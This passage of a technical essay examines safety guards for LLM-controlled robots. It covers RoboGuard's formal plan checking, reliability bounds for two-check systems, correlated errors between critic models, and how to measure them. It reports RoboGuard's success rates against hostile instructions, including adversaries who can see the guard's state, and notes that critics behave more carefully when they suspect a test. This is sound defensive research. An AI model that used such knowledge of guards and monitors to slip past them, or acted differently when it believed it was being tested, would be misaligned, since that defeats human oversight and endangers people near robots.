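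The guarantee depends on correct values for the distance, speed and braking. A wet floor reduces braking, and a depth camera may miss a glass door. The example also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person walks into the robot, no command can preserve the gap, and the engineers can at best ensure that the robot has stopped before contact. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) note that traditional methods such as barrier functions often need precise safety requirements and a known environment. "Do not harm anyone" lacks the precision of a requirement such as a distance of 0.2 metres.

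### RoboGuard's formal check on a learned translation

Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn general rules into precise ones for the robot's current surroundings. A fixed procedure then enforces those precise rules on the robot's plan. They tested it on a wheeled robot whose planner chooses commands such as going to a region or inspecting an object.

The translator receives three things: the safety rules, a description of the robot's commands, and a map that lists regions, objects, and which objects the robot can reach from which region. It never receives the user's instruction. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G means "always" and an exclamation mark means "not". If a person is standing in region 4, the translator might write:

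G(!goto(region_4))

This forbids the robot from ever going to region 4. Software converts all the constraints into a state machine, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, and feeds the plan to that machine one command at a time. If the machine finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise the procedure returns the constraints instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed.

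| Input | Where it comes from | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | People, before deployment | An omitted hazard may get no constraint |
| Robot's commands | People, before deployment | Constraints may not cover an omitted command |
| Map | Sensors and, on the real robot, a learned object detector | A missing or misnamed object may get no constraint |
| Constraints | GPT-4o, using the rules, commands and map | The procedure enforces the wrong constraint exactly |
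| Plan | A planner that also uses GPT-4o | The procedure catches it if it breaks a constraint |

If the detector misses the person in region 4, the translator has no basis in its input for forbidding that region. The state machine will then accept a plan to drive there, and the proof will still hold because the plan satisfies every existing constraint. A translation error has the same effect. Even if the map shows the person correctly, the procedure can't restore a constraint that the translator omitted.

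This arrangement still has two advantages over AutoRT's critic. If RoboGuard had vetted "move the tripod", the person behind the tripod could have appeared on the translator's map even though the plan didn't mention them. The translator also doesn't judge the plan, so it can't be biased toward a proposal written by a copy of itself. But if the map labeled a knife "utensil", RoboGuard would have no more basis than AutoRT's critic for applying a rule about blades.

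Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each worded ten ways, in three simulated settings. The robot carried out 92.3% of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it when given the most effective hostile instructions prepared without access to the guard. The rate with the guard rose to 5.2% when the adversary could see the guard's internal state. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without the guard. On the real robot, the guard blocked every unsafe plan from 35 hostile instructions, but with so few trials the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%.

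The remaining failures came from the translator, which sometimes wrote poor constraints when the timing of actions mattered or when it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate comparison on maps of an office building, 4.3% of unsafe plans got through when the translator reasoned before writing constraints, and 12.8% when it didn't. The figure rose to 25.7% when it didn't reason and its output was also more random.

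Ravichandran and colleagues treat hostile instructions as the worst case, which makes sense for a robot that takes orders from strangers. For shared errors, a wrong map or a gap in GPT-4o's knowledge is worse. Either one misleads both the planner and the translator, which both use GPT-4o, while a hostile instruction reaches only the planner. The simulated tests gave the guard a ready-made map, so they provide little evidence about errors in perception. Ravichandran and colleagues also don't compare the translator with one from another model family. They do acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures.

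### When a simple check may be perfect

However good the translator is, its errors vary from case to case, so combining it with another critic brings back the covariance problem. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to avoid this problem when a check is simple enough to have no relevant faults.

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby asked what engineers could conclude if they could assign a probability to the backup being perfect, meaning that it will never fail to act when it should, however long it runs.

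For a robot, call the critic A and the simple check B. If B is perfect, there are no joint misses. If B has a flaw, assume the worst, that it misses every case that A misses. A joint miss then requires two things to be true: A misses this case, and B has a flaw. Whether B has a flaw is a fact about its design and doesn't change from one task to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, learning that B has a flaw gives no information about whether A will miss this particular task. Therefore:

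joint miss rate ≤ A's miss rate × probability that B is imperfect

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain this with two urns. One contains every situation the system might face, and the other contains every version of the simple check that the developers might have built. The colour of a ball drawn from one urn does not affect the colour of a ball drawn from the other.

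Suppose a critic misses 5% of tasks that would drive the arm into a person, and engineers put the probability of any relevant flaw in the separation monitor at 1%. The bound on the rate at which both miss such a task is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If engineers knew only that the monitor misses 1% of these tasks, all of its misses could fall among the critic's, and the joint miss rate could be as high as 1%, twenty times the bound.

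The 0.0005 is an average over designs the engineers might have produced. Any actual monitor either has no flaw, so the joint miss rate is zero, or has one, so the rate could be as high as 5%. If a company installs the same monitor on 500 robots, either all of them have the flaw or none do.

Several conditions have to hold before anyone can use the bound.

- The hazard needs a correct definition. A monitor that perfectly keeps the gripper 0.2 metres from people is no help if the robot is holding a 0.3-metre rod.
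- "Perfect" has to cover the sensors and the rest of the design as well as the code. Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware breakdowns, which engineers have to add separately.
- The critic's miss rate must come from cases like those the robot will meet in use.
- Either check must be able to stop the robot alone.

A 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 shows why the last condition matters. Two engines stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on the plane. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A robot developer could make the same mistake by letting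 a confident critic override a distance monitor that keeps interrupting work.

The bound also assumes that no common cause makes both checks fail. If C is the probability of such a cause, Littlewood and Rushby's simplified bound becomes C + 0.0005. A critic and a distance monitor that share a depth camera could have a C of 0.001, which would triple the total to 0.0015. Improving the critic would then have little effect, because two thirds of the risk would come from the camera.

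Engineers never know the 5% or the 1% exactly, and both estimates might be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby describe a later result that covers this case and summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident in the critic's figure and 90% confident in the monitor's, they can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

The 1% is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for software that engineers have analysed very thoroughly, but admit that nobody had experience making such estimates. Testing is of limited help, because a check that rarely fails can pass a long run of tests without being perfect. Zhao and colleagues found that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even endless successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore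 also allow for a "quasi-perfect" check, whose failure rate is below some tiny value. If that value is 1 in 10,000, the bound in the example rises only from 0.0005 to about 0.0006.

RoboGuard's proof isn't enough to apply this bound to the whole guard. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a proof of correctness shows only that a system meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. The procedure that checks plans against constraints might well be perfect, but the translator that writes those constraints is known to make mistakes.

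### Hazards that need recognition

A claim of perfection is most plausible when the hazard can be defined physically, as a collision can be using only positions, speeds and forces. The robot can treat every obstacle as a person, and the only drawback is that it takes longer. Spilling bleach near food is much harder to define this way. The arm may move slowly, use little force, stay inside its driving bounds and keep well away from everyone, so none of AutoRT's automatic limits would stop it.

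| Hazard | What a fixed check can measure | What still needs recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a person | Distance, speed and force | Nothing, if every obstacle counts as a person |
| Robot lifts something too heavy | Load on the joints | Nothing, once the lift has begun |
| Robot cuts someone with a knife | Distance and speed | That the object has a blade |
| Robot spills bleach near food | Tilt of the container and distance between objects | Which container holds bleach and which objects are food |

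Industrial safety rules don't fill this gap. ISO excludes hazards from inherently dangerous loads, and its examples include acids and bases. In a factory, the engineers usually know what the robot will carry and can plan for it separately, but a robot exploring an office has to find out what it is carrying.

A developer can sometimes replace recognition with a broader physical rule. If the controller never tilts an open container by more than a few degrees, the robot is unlikely to pour out bleach, even if the VLM misidentifies the contents. The same limit prevents the robot from watering plants, which one of AutoRT's worked examples allows. The robot could still knock the container over or squeeze it too hard, so the developer would need limits on those movements too.

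Staff could also do the recognition in advance by putting machine-readable tags on approved objects, and fixed software could block the gripper from closing on anything without one. This would suit AutoRT's daily supply of toys and soda cans better than a home full of unfamiliar things. It would also block many harmless tasks, reducing the variety that was the main reason for sending the robots into real offices. The tag identifies only the container, not its contents. If someone has refilled a tagged water bottle with bleach, the software will let the robot pick it up, and a critic that sees an ordinary water bottle will probably allow it too.

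## How to measure shared errors in a robot pipeline

Nobody seems to know how often a working robot's checks fail together, as the tag-checking software and the critic might if both misjudged a refilled water bottle. A brief literature search found no study that records what the describer, the proposer and the critic each got wrong on the same robot scenes, though one may exist. Ahn and colleagues published no error counts for each stage of AutoRT. A laboratory could collect such counts without carrying out any dangerous tasks, because vetting ends before the arm moves.

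### The nearest published measurements

In the closest study, *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked seven VLMs whether scenes from science laboratories contained a hazard, such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection. The study did not involve a robot. It varied the input given to the models, and the table shows F1 scores for four of the seven. F1 combines the share of hazards a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

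| Model | Picture | Picture, after writing its own scene graph | Correct scene graph, no picture | Picture and correct scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Claude could recognise most of the hazards once it had a correct description, so most of its errors came from misreading the picture. Adding the picture to the correct graph lowered all four scores, which suggests that a misread picture can override correct text.

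These results are a rough guide at best. The pictures were synthetic, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the tested models, was used to filter them. It rejected some that plainly showed the hazard, which probably raised its own score relative to the others. It also agreed with human annotators on only 63% of a sample, so some of the pictures it kept may not show their hazard properly, which would lower every model's score. The correct graphs contained only the key objects, so they also revealed which objects mattered. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how often two models missed the same hazard.

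Reasoning is sometimes weaker than perception. In *EgoSafe* (2026), a test based on first-person footage, InternVL 3.5 scored 81 for how well its descriptions matched the reference but only 53 for its reasoning about safety. People scored 89 and 90, respectively.

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the input to a critic for a simulated robot arm. GPT-4o judged tasks from the instruction alone, with a text description of the scene, or with an image. Every version rejected the dangerous tasks in all 96 runs. Those tasks were to put a metal cup in a microwave, pour soap into a drinking mug, and put a fork on a toaster, and GPT-4o needed only the wording to reject them. The versions differed only in how often they rejected harmless tasks. In 90 runs with harmless tasks, the critic rejected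 42 from the instruction alone and 58 with the text description. It rejected none when it had the image and also reported its decision through a fixed set of functions. Because no version missed a dangerous task, the experiment can't show whether two critics would miss the same ones. Testing that requires hazards that critics sometimes fail to catch.

### Staging the scenes

Each unsafe scene should have a safe twin that differs in one detail, such as a drawer with a spoon in it instead of a knife, and both should use the same task, "pick utensil". Without the twins, a critic that rejected every utensil would score well. *HazardArena* (2026) uses twins like these. Its safety judge caught many hazards from text alone, but it also wrongly flagged 25% to 30% of the safe cases, depending on the model. Adding the image cut this to about 15%.

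The hazard should also be hard to spot for the same reasons as in ordinary work. In *SayDo* (2026), every instruction is harmless, and the danger comes from something in the scene that the model's input reveals. In early versions, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so *SayDo* now starts with one or two harmless tasks. A critic that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be in an office.

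The kinds of errors a model makes can also vary with the severity of the hazard. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-30B overlooked relevant objects most often in scenes with minor hazards, at a rate of 65.5%, while its reasoning errors rose to 17.2% in scenes with potentially fatal hazards. A laboratory that staged only severe accidents would probably underestimate perception errors.

Chakraborty and colleagues warn that staging real laboratory hazards is costly and may not get approval. Props avoid much of this problem. A blunt knife or a bleach bottle full of water will do if a person looking at the robot's camera image would take it for the real thing. People should choose the hazards, since a model from the family under test may leave out the ones it can't recognise.

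The laboratory then runs the describer and proposer once and saves the proposals, so every critic judges the same tasks. If the proposer rarely suggests anything unsafe, people can add unsafe tasks. *Physical AI* recommends that the record of an autonomous episode include the model inputs, the raw outputs, the random seed, the initial state and any human involvement. For this experiment, the log must also include both critics' verdicts on every task, even when one has already rejected it.

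### Eight versions of the critic

The experiment tests eight versions of the critic, which differ in model family and in what they see. The critic comes from either the proposer's model family or another one. It sees either the task alone or the task with one addition, which is the describer's text, a true description written by a person, or the camera image. Each version judges every task in a new conversation with the same rules.

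| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Task alone and describer's text | Misses caused by details that the proposer left out |
| Describer's text and true description | Errors that the critic inherits from the describer |
| True description and image | Errors that the critic makes in reading the image itself |
| Same and other family, with the true description | Differences in judgement between families |
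| Same and other family, with the image | Differences in perception and judgement together |

The true description is the most informative of the four inputs. Suppose the describer labels a knife a "utensil", the proposer writes "pick utensil", and critics from both families accept the task. They may have accepted it only because their input didn't mention a knife, or they may fail to apply the rule about sharp objects even when it does. To find out, the laboratory gives both critics a correct description, which mentions a bread knife beside two spoons. If both now reject the task, the describer's error caused them to accept it earlier, and changing the critic's family could not have fixed that. If both still accept it, they share an error of judgement. If only one rejects it, changing the critic's family can help, but only once the description is correct.

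For example, each critic might miss 50 of 200 unsafe tasks when given the describer's text, with 42 of those misses shared. When given the true description, each might miss 20, with 12 shared. Correcting the description would then have removed 30 shared misses, and the other 12 must have some other cause.

This works only if the true description is fair. It should match the describer's text in length and format and include the harmless clutter, or it will point the critic to the hazard. It should say what the objects are and leave the critic to work out the danger. In Chakraborty and colleagues' study, adding labels such as "flammable" to the correct graph raised the weakest model's score from 0.54 to 0.72 but lowered Llama 3.2's from 0.88 to 0.77. The description should also include only what a person could see in the robot's image. If it says that a water bottle contains bleach, the comparison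 with the image will count the missed bleach as the critic's error, even though no camera could show it.

The laboratory should also give the proposer the true description in a separate run. If the proposer then stops suggesting the knife, the describer's error caused the unsafe proposal as well as the miss.

Prompts need the same care, because if the two critics use different formats, their results may reflect the format more than the model family. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that made the model report hazards through fixed functions. Using the functions lowered GPT-4o's rate of missed hazards from 25.0% to 7.5% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.7% to 23.6%.

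An outside critic might also catch more unsafe tasks because it is a better critic overall. To check, the laboratory can repeat the experiment with a proposer from the other family. If one critic catches more of both proposers' unsafe tasks, it is probably the better critic. If each critic does better on the other family's tasks than on its own family's, shared errors are the more likely explanation.

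### Labelling where each error began

People can label an error by comparing each stage's output with the true description, starting with the describer. If the describer's text omits the knife, the error began there. If the text names the knife but the proposer writes "pick utensil", the error began with the proposer. If the critic had all the relevant facts and still accepted the task, the error came from its judgement, or from the rules if none covers the hazard. The log should keep a label for every stage, because a critic that accepted "pick utensil" might also have accepted "pick knife".

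A critic given the image should list what it sees before it gives a verdict. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) includes a suitable prompt that gives the checking model the same image as the planner and has it report anything in the plan that the image contradicts, such as a step to open a drawer that is already open. If the critic's list leaves out the knife, the labeller can record a perception error. A critic can also name the hazard and accept the task anyway. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) tests for a similar failure, in which robots recognise a hazard and then act unsafely.

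A change in a critic's verdict when its input changes is stronger evidence than the critic's explanation. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) found that many explanations that described an image correctly still gave the wrong reason why it was safe or harmful. Models with more accurate verdicts often gave no better reasons. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazards on construction sites, notes that a failure may come from vision, from language reasoning or from a conflict between them. If a critic lists the knife correctly but accepts the task when given the image and rejects it when given the true description, a conflict is a reasonable guess.

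### Two critics and 200 unsafe tasks

With the true description, critics A and B gave these results:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A catches | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

If their errors were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 20 × 20 / 200 = 2. There are 12, so the ratio is 6. The correlation is:

(12/200 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.09 ≈ 0.56

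B catches 90% of all the unsafe tasks, but only 8 of the 20 that A missed.

The test that Nogueira and colleagues used for computer programs puts 12 joint misses at 7.8 standard deviations above the expected number. An overlap this large would arise by chance about twice in a billion experiments. That figure assumes that the tasks are equally hard and independent of each other, and a robot test is unlikely to meet either condition.

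The ratio can mislead when miss rates differ. With the describer's text, each critic missed 50 tasks, and 42 of these were the same tasks, compared with 12.5 expected. The ratio is only 3.4, although the correlation is 0.79, because the ratio for two critics with equal miss rates can't exceed 1 divided by that rate. This limit is 4 for critics that miss a quarter of tasks and 10 for critics that miss a tenth. A laboratory should therefore publish all four counts.

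Checkers share some errors simply because some cases are harder than others. In *As Expected?* (2026), one model acted and also checked whether the results matched its expectations. On 300 hand-labelled cases, the check was right on 202 of 232 easy ones and 44 of 68 hard ones, an overall error rate of 18%. If a second checker had the same accuracy on each group, and the two made independent errors within each group, both would be wrong on 4.1% of cases. That is about 1.3 times the 3.2% expected if their errors were independent across all cases. Comparing checkers within groups of similar tasks removes some of this effect, though difficulty will still vary inside each group.

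Both critics have to judge the same tasks. If A had judged one set of 200 and B another, the laboratory would know that each misses about 10%, but the joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 10%.

The same applies when the laboratory compares two candidates for the second critic. Suppose B misses 12 of the 20 tasks that A missed, and a third critic, C, misses only 6. If the laboratory treated these as results from separate samples of 200, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.23). McNemar's exact test instead uses only the tasks on which B and C disagree. If C caught six tasks that B missed and B caught none that C missed, p is 0.03. If C caught nine that B missed but missed three that B caught, the totals are the same but p is 0.15. The laboratory needs a record of each task to tell these two cases apart.

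### Why scenes are the unit

A single scene can produce ten tasks about the same pair of scissors, and a critic that misjudges the scissors may get all ten wrong. Suppose the 200 tasks come from 40 scenes, with five tasks each, and the correlation between results within a scene is 0.5. Under the survey formula for correlated models, each scene's five tasks count as about 1.7 independent ones, and all 200 count as about 67.

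To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst can draw a sample of 40 scenes at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculate the results. Each scene drawn brings all its tasks, its twin and every critic's verdicts. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the results vary. If all 12 joint misses came from three scenes, about 4% of the samples would contain no joint misses, but this would practically never happen if they came from 12 scenes. Using the same prop knife in 30 scenes creates a similar problem, so the laboratory should vary the objects as well as the rooms.

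A few hundred scenes may be enough to measure a large effect, such as the fall from 42 joint misses to 12 after correcting the description. Differences between families will probably be much smaller. If the correlations that Bugaud found on photographs applied to hazards, both critics would miss 7.0% of unsafe tasks when the second came from the same family as the first, and 5.8% when it came from another family. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take roughly 2,300 unsafe scenes with one task each. This estimate assumes that the two possible second critics make unrelated mistakes on the tasks that the first critic misses. A laboratory with a small budget should start by measuring the effect of correcting descriptions.

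### What a clean result supports

Suppose two critics share no misses in 3,000 independent unsafe scenes. If the true joint miss rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. With no shared misses, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of scenes.

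With no joint misses in 200 scenes, the upper bound on the joint miss rate is 1.5%. Two critics that each miss 10% of hazards would have a joint miss rate of 1% if their errors were independent, so this result couldn't confirm that they do as well as independence predicts. Even a bound of 0.1% would allow five joint misses a year in a large fleet whose robots met 5,000 such hazards.

The bound covers only hazards like those in the test. A test on 3,000 scenes with knives and hot drinks provides no evidence about swollen batteries, and 3,000 photographs of one table from slightly different angles do not count as 3,000 independent scenes. A new version of either model needs a new test, because it may fail on different cases.

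### Audits of accepted tasks

Staged scenes can't show which hazards a fleet encounters in operation, and the fleet's ordinary logs are little help. When two critics accept "pick utensil", the log entry is the same whether the object was a spoon or a knife. If the robot picks up the knife without hurting anyone, the recording may count as a success.

Random audits can find some of these cases. Suppose the critics accept 9,000 tasks in a month, and 30 of those tasks are unsafe. A person checks 1,000 accepted tasks, chosen at random, and finds three that both critics should have rejected. The best estimate for the whole month is 27 joint misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 79. If the person found none, there could still be as many as 27 joint misses that month.

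An audit of accepted tasks shows how many unsafe tasks the critics jointly missed. It doesn't show how correlated the critics' errors are, because the correlation also depends on how many unsafe tasks each critic caught. The auditor therefore also needs random samples of disputed and rejected tasks. The sampling rates can differ between groups, as long as the analysis corrects for them. For example, if a person checks one in ten tasks from a group, each unsafe task found there counts as ten.

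The auditor should look at the room before the arm moves, without knowing the critics' verdicts. An auditor who reads only the describer's text will rely on the word "utensil", as the critics did. Refusals by AutoRT's teleoperators can't serve as a random audit because the operators reviewed only their own demonstrations.

Replacing the auditor with a third model would be cheaper, but that model may accept the same unsafe tasks as the critics and make the joint miss rate look lower than it is. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating the results against verified answers for each pair of model and judge, so a laboratory would still need people to label a random sample. People also miss hazards, so a second person should independently check part of the audit. When an audit reveals a hazard nobody had thought to stage, the laboratory can build that scene and its safe twin, run the eight critics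 on both, and find out where the error began.
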